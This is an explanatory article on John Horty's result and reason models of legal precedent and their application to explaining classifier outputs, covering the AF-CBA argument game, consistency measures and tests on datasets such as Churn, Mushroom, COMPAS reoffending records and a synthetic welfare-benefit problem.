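# John Horty's Models of Precedent in Explainable AI and Case-Based Argumentation

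## What are Horty's models of precedent, and why read training data as past cases?

John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, College Park, has worked for more than two decades on formal models of precedent, the way past court decisions bind later ones. Since about 2020, other researchers, mostly in the Netherlands, have applied these models to explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use or are affected by them. These researchers treat the training examples of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, as if they were decided court cases, and check whether a new output agrees with them.

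Horty's models start from a legal problem. In a common-law system, much of the law comes from earlier decisions rather than statutes, and the doctrine of *stare decisis* requires courts to treat like cases alike. New cases rarely repeat old ones, so an earlier decision has to generalise far enough to bind a court that faces different facts, while still leaving that court some freedom. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) remarked that law students quickly master reasoning from precedent and practitioners use it every day, but that a clear statement of its logic has proved much harder to find. Horty (2025) addresses the same question in a book, *The Logic of Precedent*.

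### Factors and the result model

Comparing cases requires a common way of describing them. Horty takes his from HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley that generated arguments for both sides of trade-secret disputes, and from its successor CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. It describes each case by its *factors*, yes-or-no features that each always favour one of the two possible outcomes.

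Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, give a trade-secret example in which the plaintiff claims that the defendant misused a secret. Three factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the defendant bribed an employee, and the plaintiff took security measures. Three favour the defendant: the information was obtainable elsewhere, the product was open to reverse engineering, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. Suppose a court found for the plaintiff in a case with deception and security measures on one side, and an alternative source and disclosure on the other. The decision shows that the first pair outweighed the second, though not how much each factor weighed. Adding factors for the plaintiff or removing factors for the defendant cannot reverse that.

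Horty's *result model* consists of this thought and nothing more. A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case when two conditions hold:

- the new case has every factor for that outcome that the precedent had;
- the new case has no factor against that outcome that the precedent lacked.

This is *a fortiori* reasoning, which means that if one case won, any case at least as strong must win too. If the disclosure is removed from the example, the plaintiff must still win. If the deception is replaced with bribery, the precedent no longer determines the outcome. A lawyer would say that both are underhand ways to get at a secret, but the model has no way to treat one factor as a substitute for another.

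Van Woerkom (2025), in the Utrecht doctoral thesis *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, credits Roth with also formulating this principle, in 2003. Horty was developing the result model at about the same time, and it first appeared in 2004.

### Dimensions, with numbers

Yes-or-no factors leave out a lot of information. A factor can represent whether a person has a criminal record but not how many convictions they have, and most machine-learning data are more like the number of convictions. Horty's *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019) therefore extended the model to *dimensions*, which are features with several values ordered by how strongly they favour an outcome. The order determines only which of two values is better for a given side, so a value need not favour either side outright.

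In symbols, let $F(d)$ be the value that a fact situation $F$ has on dimension $d$, and let $v \preceq_s w$ mean that value $w$ favours outcome $s$ at least as strongly as value $v$. Then $F$ is at least as strong for $s$ as an earlier situation $G$ when this holds on every dimension:

$$G \preceq_s F \quad \text{if and only if} \quad G(d) \preceq_s F(d) \ \text{ for every dimension } d.$$

The set of decided cases is the *case base*. It forces outcome $s$ in $F$ when it contains some case $G$ with outcome $s$ such that $G \preceq_s F$. One such precedent is enough, but ten precedents that each narrowly fail this condition do not force the outcome together.

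*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), an article that shares its main title with the thesis, illustrates this with judgments of whether a convict is at high or low risk of reoffending. The two dimensions are age and number of prior offences, and being younger or having more priors counts towards high risk. Suppose the one precedent is a 30-year-old with 5 priors, judged high risk. A 24-year-old with 10 priors is younger and has more priors, so the precedent forces a high-risk judgment. A 40-year-old with 10 priors has more priors but is older, and the precedent leaves that case open because the model has no way to weigh the five extra offences against the ten extra years.

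The same comparison can turn up conflicts inside a case base. A case base is *inconsistent* when it contains a case with one outcome while some other case in it forces the opposite outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues give this one:

| Age | Prior offences | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low |
| 35 | 5 | low |
| 45 | 4 | low |
| 30 | 2 | high |
| 35 | 7 | high |
| 40 | 3 | high |

The conflict is between the 40-year-old with 3 priors, judged high risk, and the 35-year-old with 5, judged low. The 35-year-old is younger and has more priors, so if the first judgment stands, the second should have been "high", and if the second stands, the first should have been "low". A contradiction always involves one case with each outcome, and the model doesn't identify which of them is the mistake. Contradictions also affect new cases. For a 38-year-old with 4 priors, who falls between the two,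 the case base forces both outcomes at once. The remaining four cases conflict with nothing, so the *consistency percentage*, the share of cases whose outcome no other case contradicts a fortiori, is four in six, or 67%.

Case bases have gaps as well as conflicts. The table does not settle the case of a 45-year-old with 7 priors, who is older than anyone in the high-risk rows and has more priors than anyone in the low-risk rows. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that no finite case base on these two dimensions, however large, can force an outcome for every possible person, because there could always be someone a year older than the oldest high-risk precedent and with one more prior than any low-risk precedent.

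If a case base forces an outcome, every larger case base that includes it also forces that outcome. This property is tidy in a logic, but it means that a badly decided case stays binding until somebody removes it.

### The reason model

Judges usually give reasons for their verdicts, but the result model ignores them. Horty's *reason model*, which the 2011 article presents alongside the result model, takes them into account. In this model, a precedent consists of the facts, the outcome and a reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winner that the court relied on. The decision shows that those factors alone outweighed all the factors favouring the loser, and later courts must not reverse that ranking.

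Van Woerkom's example again concerns reoffending, this time with factors. A court judges a married man over 21, with a high-school diploma and no criminal record, to be at low risk. His marriage, age and diploma count towards low risk and his sex counts against it. Under the result model, this decision binds later courts only for people who are married, over 21, hold a diploma and have no record. The reason model constrains later courts more. Suppose the court relied on the diploma and age alone. Then under the reason model, a later court must also judge an unmarried man over 21 with a diploma and no record to be at low risk, while the result model lets the court decide either way.

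Van Woerkom shows that the result model imposes exactly the same constraint as the reason model once we remove from each precedent the favourable factors the court did not rely on (here, the marriage). A training set records outcomes but almost never the reasons for them, so we usually cannot tell from it which factors to remove. The AI work therefore uses the result model.

Even with recorded reasons, the gain on typical data might be small. Horty (2019) found that the two models coincide once features are dimensions. If the court that rated the 30-year-old with 5 priors "high risk" gave the number of priors as its reason, a later court that prefers "low" for a 31-year-old with 5 priors can cite the ground that this person is at least 31. That ground did not hold in the precedent, so the earlier court never ranked it below the number of priors, and the later decision is consistent with the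 precedent. A later court can do the same whenever the new case supports the earlier outcome even slightly less on any dimension, so precedents bind only a fortiori. Horty explored two repairs. One bars a court from answering an earlier rule with a new rule about the same dimension. The other admits only rules that meet some standard of acceptability, such as using a salient value as the threshold, which would block "at least 31" unless 31 marked a recognised boundary.

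Horty and others have criticized the result model as an account of what courts do. One complaint is that courts reason in steps, whereas the result model goes directly from the basic facts to the verdict. A judge deciding on bail, for example, may first settle whether the defendant is likely to reoffend, and only then weigh that finding against the defendant's ties to the community. Van Woerkom and colleagues have built hierarchical versions of the model to deal with this. These versions are still debated, and *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) answers objections from Trevor Bench-Capon. The complaint matters less when the model is used on AI systems, because there it only has to state a minimal standard that a body of decisions ought to meet, not describe how judges think. The a fortiori principle is a plausible candidate for that standard.

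### A row of data as a decided case

Formally, a classifier's training data can be read as a set of past court cases with little change. The feature values in each row are the fact situation, and the row's label, one of two categories, is the verdict. The training set is the case base, and a new input is the *focus case*, whose outcome somebody wants to decide, justify or check.

One reason to read training data as past cases is practical. Prakken and Ratsma point out that outsiders often cannot inspect a classifier because it is a trade secret, and that they may learn little from inspecting it anyway. Explaining its outputs with precedents requires only the training data, the direction in which each feature counts, and the ability to see what the classifier outputs for a given input.

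*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) makes the link between precedent and classifiers exact for yes-or-no factors. It considers classifiers that can answer "plaintiff", "defendant" or "undetermined" and that are monotone for both sides. If such a classifier decides for one side in a situation, it also decides for that side in every situation that keeps all the factors for that side and adds none against it. The paper proves that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind reproduces all its decisions. No monotone classifier can therefore fit an inconsistent training set without error.

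The analogy is weaker for labels, which don't always mean what verdicts do. A verdict is a decision by someone with authority, who should have considered earlier verdicts. The labels used to train a risk-scoring tool may instead record whether a person reoffended. If a 35-year-old with 5 priors does not reoffend and a 40-year-old with 3 does, the result model counts the pair as a contradiction, even though nobody has made a mistake or treated anyone unequally.

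It also makes two assumptions about the features. One is that each feature favours an outcome in a fixed direction that is known beforehand. This looks reasonable for age and prior offences, and research on reoffending supports it. But Prakken and Ratsma note that low and high blood pressure both point towards disease, while normal readings point away from it, so no single ordering from "less" to "more" works.

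The other assumption is that features act independently, so that a value which favours an outcome does so whatever the other values are. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor gave the standard counterexample in 1998. Rain is a reason not to go jogging, and so is heat, but the two together may be a reason to go, since rain cools the runner. If someone stayed at home on a hot, dry day, the result model requires staying at home on a hot, rainy day too, because the rainy day has the same reason against jogging plus another one. That may be the wrong answer, and Van Woerkom and colleagues accept that the model can impose constraint incorrectly in such situations. This is a particular problem for the AI application, because people often choose complex classifiers to capture interactions between features. Prakken and Ratsma concede that their approach may suit non-linear models less well.

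Researchers have used the result model in three ways, which differ in what counts as a precedent. Prakken and Ratsma use it to *justify* a classifier's output. Their method (later called AF-CBA, for a fortiori case-based argumentation) treats the training data as precedents, takes the output as given, and constructs an argument for it from a similar past case. The argument sets out the assumptions under which the output would be defensible, but not how the classifier arrived at it.

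A second use is to audit a set of decisions, and the system's own past outputs can serve as the case base. If a risk tool has rated a 20-year-old with 2 priors and no diploma as high risk, it should give the same rating to anyone aged 20 or younger with at least 2 priors and no diploma. The share of outputs that break such constraints measures how inconsistent the tool is. Van Woerkom calls this a concrete measure of "decision fairness", which seems generous because a tool that rated everyone as high risk would be perfectly consistent.

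The third use is to *decide* new cases, with the forced outcome as the answer. The Dutch National Police Lab AI has done this in a tool that helps staff classify web shops as fraudulent or not, and Daphne Odekerken and colleagues have extended the theory to cases where a feature's value is known only to within a range. Gaps in the case base matter most for this use, because when no precedent forces an outcome, as with the 45-year-old with 7 priors, the model gives no answer and the decision has to be made some other way.

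## How does Prakken and Ratsma's method defend a classifier's output, and how did it do in tests?

AF-CBA defends a classifier's output by simulating a dispute between two lawyers over past cases. It uses the training data and the direction of each feature, without access to the classifier's internal workings. Prakken presented the method in 2020, in the first version of *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, and Prakken and Ratsma published an extended version with experiments in 2022. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) still describe what it produces as after-the-fact justifications.

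### The argument game

The rules come from a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which represents a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. A proponent opens by citing a precedent with the same outcome as the classifier's output. An opponent attacks the citation, the proponent attacks that attack, and they take turns until one has no move left and loses. The opponent may use any attack, but the proponent may only attack with arguments that the opponent's last argument does not attack back. An explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, meaning it has a reply to every attack the opponent could make.

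The proponent must also open with a *best precedent*. A precedent has a relevant difference from the focus case wherever the focus case is weaker for the outcome. A precedent is best if no other precedent with that outcome has a proper subset of its relevant differences.

In the trade-secret example, one court found for the plaintiff in a case where deception and security measures favored the plaintiff, and an alternative source and disclosure favored the defendant. Suppose another court found for the defendant in a case where bribery favored the plaintiff, and an alternative source and disclosure again favored the defendant. In the focus case, bribery and security measures favor the plaintiff, and reverse engineering and disclosure favor the defendant. The classifier's output is "plaintiff", and neither precedent forces an outcome. The proponent cites the deception case, and the game runs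 as follows.

| Opponent's attack | Proponent's reply |
|---|---|
| The focus case lacks the deception. | Bribery substitutes for deception, since both are dishonest ways to get a secret. |
| The focus case adds reverse engineering, which favours the defendant. | Reverse engineering substitutes for "obtainable elsewhere", since either way outsiders could get the information. |
| The defendant won the bribery case. | After both substitutions, the deception case has no relevant difference from the focus case. |

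The proponent cannot defeat the bribery case just by citing the deception case again, because neither precedent is closer to the focus case than the other. Instead, the proponent rewrites the deception case, replacing deception with bribery and the alternative source with reverse engineering. The rewritten precedent has exactly the same four factors as the focus case, so it forces "plaintiff" there. No court decided the rewritten case, so the defence depends on whether the two substitutions are sound, which the user has to judge.

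The proponent could also have replied by *cancelling*. The missing deception might not matter because the alternative source is missing too, and the bribery might outweigh the reverse engineering. Prakken and Ratsma do not specify what would support such claims, which is why they call their model "top-level". They suggest that CATO's hierarchy of factors could support substitutions, and that a ranking of values, such as one that places honesty above economic competition, could support cancellations.

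With dimensions, the method uses only two moves. In *worse*, the opponent lists the features on which the focus case is weaker than the precedent. In *compensates*, the proponent claims that features on which it is stronger make up for the weakness. Suppose the plaintiff in the deception case had told 20 outsiders and restricted entry by visitors, while the plaintiff in the focus case told 10 and only controlled access to the premises. The opponent objects that the focus case has no deception, weaker security and a product open to reverse engineering. The proponent answers that the bribery, the smaller number of outsiders, or both, compensate. The method then replaces the precedent's values on the weaker features with those of the focus case. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is crude. A user can at least argue about whether bribery resembles deception, but the proponent gives no reason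 why some features compensate for others.

### Why the proponent always wins

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if the focus case is at least as strong on one or more features as some precedent with the outcome being defended. The proof depends on allowing the set of compensating features to be empty. When it is empty, the proponent simply asserts that the differences don't matter, and the opponent has no move against this. If the classifier had answered "defendant", the proponent could have defended that too, starting from the bribery case, so winning is not evidence that the output is right. The useful information is what the proponent had to assume, which depends on how the output relates to the case base.

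If the case base forces the output and not its opposite, the proponent ends the game by citing a precedent with no relevant differences. This is a trivial explanation. For one mushroom that a classifier labelled poisonous, Prakken and Ratsma show a poisonous precedent with the same fishy odour and narrow gills. The two mushrooms differ in cap shape, habitat and other features, but none of these differences makes the new mushroom a weaker case for "poisonous".

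If the case base forces neither outcome, the user gets a list of assumptions. One telecom customer, whom the classifier expected to stay, had been a member for 3 months less than the customer in the precedent and had spent $21 less in total, both of which count towards leaving. This customer was also male, shared the membership with a partner, paid $7 less per month and paid by automatic bank transfer, all of which count towards staying. The output follows from the precedent if those four advantages outweigh the two drawbacks. A user who doubts that being male should count can object to that specific point.

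If the case base forces only the opposite outcome, the proponent must use empty compensation. This shows the user that accepting the output means contradicting at least one past case. Either the classifier is wrong or the past case is an exception, and the method cannot determine which.

An inconsistent case base can also force both outcomes. In the admissions data, one applicant to a master's programme scored at least as well on every measure as someone labelled "admitted", and no better on any measure than someone labelled "declined". The explanation then shows both precedents. It still counts as trivial, because the proponent's precedent has no relevant difference for the opponent to point to.

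### The approach it grew out of

The main inspiration for AF-CBA was a method that makes its own predictions. *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) explains it with the example of Bob, who wants to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. Cases are described by yes-or-no features that don't favour either outcome in advance. The method starts from a default outcome, here that the price is reasonable, and lets past cases attack it. A past case attacks another with the opposite outcome if it has all the other's features and at least one more, unless the features of a third case with the attacker's outcome fall between the two. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes that past case from the debate.

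Bob's room is small and en-suite, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. The default is that the room is inside the price range. A past case of a small room outside the range attacks this default, but a past case of a small, en-suite room inside the range attacks the first case, so the default stands. If we add a past case of a small, en-suite, open-plan room outside the range, the outcome for Bob's room changes to outside the range.

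Unlike AF-CBA, Čyras and colleagues' method works when nobody knows which side a feature favours. But it can discard useful precedents. Suppose a past plaintiff won despite a factor for the defendant that the new case lacks. The new plaintiff should then win a fortiori, but the method discards the precedent because the new case lacks that factor. When Prakken and Ratsma ran the method on their trade-secret example, the deception case did not appear in the explanation, whichever outcome they used as the default. The method also detects conflicts only between cases with identical features, so it misses the a fortiori contradictions that AF-CBA finds. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) relaxes the subset test by using a partial order to determine which data points count as exceptions to which others. Its method still makes the prediction itself, whereas AF-CBA defends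 a prediction made by a separate classifier.

### The 2022 tests

Prakken and Ratsma tested AF-CBA on three public datasets. Mushroom labels hypothetical mushrooms as edible or poisonous, Churn records whether telecom customers cancelled, and Admission covers applicants to a master's programme. They used each case once as the focus case, treating its recorded label as the output to defend and all the other cases as possible precedents. They set the direction of each feature by its correlation with the outcome. These are early results, and the tests did not involve users.

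| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistency percentage | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Trivial explanations | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Best precedents per case, on average | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same, for non-trivial explanations only | 9 | 19 | 6 |

The consistency percentage is roughly the chance that no past case contradicts the outcome a user receives. More than half of the cases in the Churn dataset conflict with another case. This is not surprising, since customers with similar profiles want different things. A small share of unusual cases causes much of the conflict, and removing 11.4% of the cases makes the rest consistent. The percentage also depends on the size of the dataset. In a random sample of 500 Churn cases, 84.2% were consistent, because each case had fewer others to conflict with. Comparing the percentages of two datasets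 without considering their sizes would be a mistake.

The trivial explanations are a bigger problem for the method. More than nine times in ten, the user sees a matching precedent and no argument about differences, so the substitutions and compensations that distinguish AF-CBA are rarely used. A larger case base makes this worse because it is more likely to contain a precedent that forces the outcome. In the samples of 500, the share of trivial explanations was 77.0% for Mushroom and 62.2% for Churn. Prakken and Ratsma wonder whether the model suits only small sets of cases, which are common in law. They suggest also showing the user some cases with the opposite outcome, even where the game does not require it.

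The number of best precedents matters because the explanation cites only one. An applicant who is shown one earlier applicant's file could, on average, have been shown any of 106 that are equally good by the method's standard. Someone could therefore choose the file that makes the decision look most reasonable.

In the samples of 500, the proponent almost never needed an empty compensation. Only one focus case in 1,500 left no other way to defend any of its best precedents. But the experiments accepted any stronger feature as compensation for any weaker ones, so the result shows only that focus cases nearly always had some advantage over the precedent, but not that the advantage was large enough.

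These tests all used recorded labels, but in practice the method would defend a classifier's predictions, some of which would be wrong. Prakken and Ratsma therefore ran a further test using the best of six classifiers on each dataset. They left out Mushroom because several classifiers made no errors on it.

| Share of trivial explanations | Admission | Churn (sample of 500) | Churn (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
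| Correct predictions | 95.1% | 75.6% | 96.9% |
| Incorrect predictions | 68.8% | 59.3% | 93.5% |

A trivial explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right, and on the full Churn data it is almost no evidence, since 93.5% of the wrong predictions also had one. This is partly because a classifier's errors are not random. If we flip the label of every Churn case, only about 52% of the flipped labels get a trivial explanation. A classifier probably tends to make mistakes where the wrong label has plenty of precedents.

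A non-trivial explanation is more informative because it is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. On Admission, 31.3% of wrong predictions had one, compared with 4.9% of correct ones, a ratio of more than six to one. On the full Churn data, the ratio was about two to one. The Admission ratio could easily shift in a larger test because the classifier got few of the 500 cases wrong.

Users also have reason to trust a prediction less when the precedents for a case conflict. The Churn classifier's F1 score was 0.891 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones, where precedents conflict. F1 combines the share of cases given a label that should have it with the share of cases that should have the label that are given it.

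### Choosing precedents and limiting compensation

Several papers have since tried to repair these weaknesses. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues traced the surplus of best precedents to how the original rule compares differences. Suppose the focus case is a 40-year-old with 2 prior offences, rated high risk. A 20-year-old with 3 priors differs relevantly on both age and priors, while a 50-year-old with 4 priors differs relevantly only on priors. The 50-year-old looks like the better precedent, but the original rule keeps both because it compares features together with their values, so "3 priors" and "4 priors" count as unrelated differences.

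Their replacement counts the features with relevant differences and keeps the precedents with the fewest. Among those, it prefers the ones that share the most values with the focus case. On the same three datasets, the average number of best precedents fell from 82 to 5.6, from 77 to 2.1 and from 106 to 2.6, which leaves far less room to choose a convenient precedent. Van Woerkom and colleagues call the new rule somewhat ad hoc, and it treats a one-year age gap the same as a thirty-year one.

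They also asked what should count as compensation. One could stipulate, for instance, that four or more priors outweigh everything else. They proposed some general conditions, and one is that if certain advantages compensate for a weakness, those advantages plus others should too. Given this condition, allowing empty compensation causes a problem. If a weakness can be compensated for with no advantages at all, then any advantages will also do, and every precedent the proponent may cite justifies the output. A win is informative only if the method rejects some compensations, in which case the proponent will sometimes lose.

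Another difficulty is that the original definition looks only at the focus case's values. One might excuse a 50-year-old for being a weaker case for high risk than a 45-year-old precedent, since five years is a small gap. But a rule that excuses "age 50" would also excuse it against a 20-year-old precedent. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore define a *justification relation* between whole cases. It includes every pair in which the precedent forces the outcome, plus any other pairs the designer accepts.

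With this relation, the argument game is unnecessary. The proponent has a winning strategy for a precedent exactly when the precedent forces the outcome or the designer's rule accepts the compensation, as van Woerkom's thesis also sets out. The dialogue may help people follow the reasoning, but the designer's choices about directions, citable precedents and compensations determine the result before the game starts. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification is likely to become a rationalisation unless those choices match the classifier's real reasons.

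### Inconsistent or missing data

The simplest way to deal with contradictions is to delete the cases that cause the most of them, as Prakken and Ratsma did when they measured how many cases had to be removed. Peters, Bex and Prakken object in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (2023) that this makes the justification less transparent, because the classifier learned from the deleted cases too. They keep every case and give each precedent a score between 0 and 1 for its *authoritativeness*, the degree to which the other cases support citing it for its outcome. The idea first appeared in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* (2022).

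Suppose two customers have identical features and both stayed, while two others are identical to each other but only one stayed. The proponent should prefer to cite one of the first pair, because their outcomes agree. This in effect weakens the claim that cases like this *always* get an outcome to the claim that they *usually* do. That seems to fit data like Churn better, but it moves away from Horty's model, in which one precedent is enough to bind.

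The same paper drops the requirement to have the training data. If the owner of a classifier will not release the data, outsiders can collect the classifier's earlier predictions and cite those as precedents. The user then learns only what the classifier did in earlier cases, rather than what a person decided or what actually happened, as the training data would show. If the classifier is wrong about a whole group of people in the same way, its past errors will serve as precedents for the next one.

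*An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) instead uses the reason model. It builds on work by Ilaria Canavotto, who developed Horty's suggestion that a court inheriting contradictory precedents need not resolve them but must not add new contradictions.

Their example concerns people who move abroad and want to change their tax address. In one precedent, someone had spent only a month abroad but had a permanent job there, and the home country won because the stay was short. In another, a person with a short stay and a foreign job also had a foreign bank account, and won because of the job. The two rulings contradict each other on whether a short stay outweighs a job. In the new case, a person with a short stay and a foreign job still owns a house at home. Ruling for this person would mean that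 the job outweighs the short stay and the house together. That would contradict the first precedent in a new way, since the short stay alone outweighed the job there. Ruling for the home country creates no new conflict, so the court must do that.

The explanation is again an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent argues that a short stay favours the home country. The opponent adds the job and relies on the ruling for the taxpayer. The proponent then adds the house, and the opponent has no answer. The user can see that the house decided the matter. But the framework needs yes-or-no factors and a recorded reason for every precedent, which training data almost never include. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues also leave open how to explain cases the court may decide either way.

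## Do real data and a real risk-scoring tool follow precedent?

Prakken and Ratsma's tests did not explain why some datasets are so much less consistent than others. In a 2024 journal article, Van Woerkom and colleagues investigated this by applying Horty's result model to records of who reoffended, invented benefit claims and several other datasets. The difference depends largely on what the labels record.

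### Landmarks, completeness and the Z3 solver

A *landmark case* is one whose outcome no other case forces. In the earlier example with six people, the 35-year-old with 7 priors is not a landmark. The 40-year-old with 3 priors is also labeled high risk, on weaker grounds, and this already forces "high" for the 35-year-old. Deleting the 35-year-old would not change which outcomes the case base forces.

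Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that, in general, a case base forces an outcome in a new case exactly when its landmarks do. If a precedent forces the outcome in the new case, any weaker precedent that forces the same outcome in that precedent also forces it in the new case. In a finite case base, moving to weaker precedents in this way must end at a landmark. A few dozen rows may therefore account for all the constraint in a dataset of thousands.

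A case base is *complete* when it forces an outcome for every possible case. If it is also consistent, it forces exactly one outcome for each case and so works as a classifier.

To check these properties, van Woerkom and colleagues use Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution. They translate the case base $C$ into two formulas, one per outcome. With $x_d$ as the value of an unknown case on dimension $d$, the formula for outcome $s$ is

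$$\Phi_s = \bigvee_{(F,s)\in C} \ \bigwedge_{d} \ F(d) \preceq_s x_d .$$

The formula $\Phi_s$ is true of exactly those cases in which the case base forces $s$. To check a focus case, we add the condition that $x$ equals that case. If $\Phi_0 \wedge \Phi_1$ has a solution, the case base forces both outcomes for some case and is inconsistent. If some $x$ satisfies neither formula, the case base is incomplete, and Z3 returns that $x$ as an example of a case with no forced outcome. For the largest dataset, each check involves about 1.2 million comparisons, which Z3 can handle.

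### Which way does each feature count?

Prakken and Ratsma set the direction of each feature by its correlation with the outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of all the features, and use the sign of each feature's weight as its direction.

The two methods can disagree. For example, telecom customers who have spent a lot in total are often long-standing customers, so high total spending may correlate with staying even if, among customers who joined at the same time, the bigger spenders leave more often. Correlation also works poorly for rare categories, because the coefficient for a value that few cases have is always close to zero, whatever those cases have in common. This distorted the order of the race categories in the reoffending data.

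The table gives the consistency percentage under each method, with the number of landmarks in brackets.

| Dataset | Cases | Correlation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 7,010 | 59.2% (1,259) | 95.6% (6,009) |
| Admission | 500 | 80.2% (41) | 91.2% (90) |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 98.8% (23) | 100% (23) |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% (88) | same |
| Reoffending, age and priors only | 1,342 | 4.2% (12) | same |
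| The same, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100% (6) | same |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% (18) | same |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% (634) | 48.5% (462) |
| Welfare benefit, four features | 32,876 | 67.3% (10) | 66% (5) |

The correlation method's consistency figure for Churn, 59.2%, is well above the 48.4% that Prakken and Ratsma found. Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the difference to their removal of duplicate rows, but their dataset has only 22 fewer cases, far too few to explain a gap of almost 11 points. They take the rise to 95.6% under regression as a sign that regression is the better method. The landmark counts suggest instead that consistency rises because the precedents constrain very few outcomes. Under regression, 86% of the customers are landmarks, which means that hardly any customer's outcome follows from another's. If a method gives opposite directions to two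 features that rise together, such as length of membership and total spending, one customer will seldom be at least as strong as another on both. Few customers can then be compared, and cases that cannot be compared cannot contradict each other.

The welfare data show how fragile the choice can be. Distance to a hospital has a correlation of 0.001 with the outcome and a regression weight of −0.01. Both are practically zero, but their opposite signs flip the feature's direction, and consistency drops from 71.1% to 48.5%. Van Woerkom and colleagues accept that a slightly different sample could have reversed the result.

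Directions need not be set by statistics alone. According to slides on decision making in Dutch administrative law, Joep Nouwens, a master's student at Utrecht, used van Woerkom's software to set directions for 123 features in a case base of 15,843 cases, then had experts check them. Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that when the aim is to explain a classifier, it may be better to take the directions from the classifier, since the explanation should reflect how it treats each feature.

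### What people did, and how a rule would judge them

The reoffending data come from a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed the tool, which has been used across the United States. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica alleged racial discrimination and published records of people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored in 2013 and 2014. Later work found serious flaws in ProPublica's analysis, but researchers still use the data.

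The journal article labels each case by whether the person committed a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking, rather than by the COMPAS score. The features are age, sex, number of priors, days in jail, days in custody and whether the charge was a felony. Only 473 of the 5,873 cases are consistent.

Two outliers cause much of the inconsistency. One is a 49-year-old woman with no priors and no days in jail, charged with a misdemeanour, who reoffended. Apart from her age, every feature has the value that points least towards reoffending, so everyone aged 49 or under is at least as strong a case for reoffending as she is. Her case forces the outcome "will reoffend" for all of them, including 2,296 people who did not reoffend.

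The other is a 23-year-old man with 11 priors and 70 days in jail, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. His case forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, 1,765 of whom did reoffend. These two cases contradict three-quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. Deleting the two would probably resolve less than three-quarters of the inconsistency, because the next most extreme cases must contradict many of the same cases.

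This is awkward for AF-CBA. Whenever a classifier predicts that a defendant aged 49 or under will reoffend, the proponent can cite the 49-year-old woman and win without arguing about any differences.

Van Woerkom and colleagues then tested whether the labels were to blame. They cut the data to age and priors, which left 1,342 distinct cases and a consistency of 4.2%. They replaced the labels with the output of a short rule that Elaine Angelino and colleagues had extracted from the COMPAS data in 2018, minus its clause about sex. The rule predicts reoffending for:

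- anyone aged 18 to 20;
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 priors;
- anyone with more than 3 priors.

With duplicates removed, the relabelled data contain 907 cases, all consistent, and only 6 landmarks. A check with the Z3 solver confirmed that the case base forces "low risk" exactly where the rule gives it. The case base does not force "high risk" everywhere the rule gives it, because someone can always be older than the oldest precedent. If we treat all ages over 99 as one value and add a single person of that age with 4 priors, the case base becomes complete, and five landmarks reproduce the whole rule.

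Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending does not follow precedent, although judgements of risk should. For example, when an older woman with a clean record reoffends, this has almost no influence on what other people do.

The distinction is convincing, but the experiment only illustrates it. The relabelled data had to score 100%, because this rule never lowers a person's risk for being younger or having more priors. No human made these judgements. Van Woerkom's thesis proposes a more informative test, on magistrates' bail decisions in two Pennsylvania counties.

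Van Woerkom and colleagues also describe the consistency percentage as a measure of how well a straight line could separate the two outcomes. This description is too narrow, because the relabelled cases are fully consistent even though no straight line separates them. The model requires only that moving a feature in its assigned direction never makes the outcome less likely.

### When one feature changes the meaning of another

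The welfare data don't meet even this weaker requirement. Trevor Bench-Capon invented the welfare benefit in 1993 to test neural networks. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient. A longer distance therefore helps some claimants and hurts others, which violates the independence assumption.

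In the version with four features (age, sex, type of patient and distance), about two-thirds of claims are consistent overall, but this combines 86.4% of refused claims with none of the successful ones. One refused claim has the most favourable value on every feature, given the directions the method assigned, and failed only because its distance was wrong for its type of patient. Following it as a precedent means refusing every possible claimant. An audit that reports one percentage for both outcomes would not show this problem.

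To confirm the cause, van Woerkom and colleagues went back to the full data and removed distance, type of patient and sex. Sex matters only because women reach pension age at 60 and men at 65. They also relabelled the claims using a rule based only on the remaining features, with a pension age of 60 for everyone. All 96,348 remaining cases were consistent. This result depends on the relabelling, because under the old labels, claims that failed because of distance would have looked like unexplained refusals.

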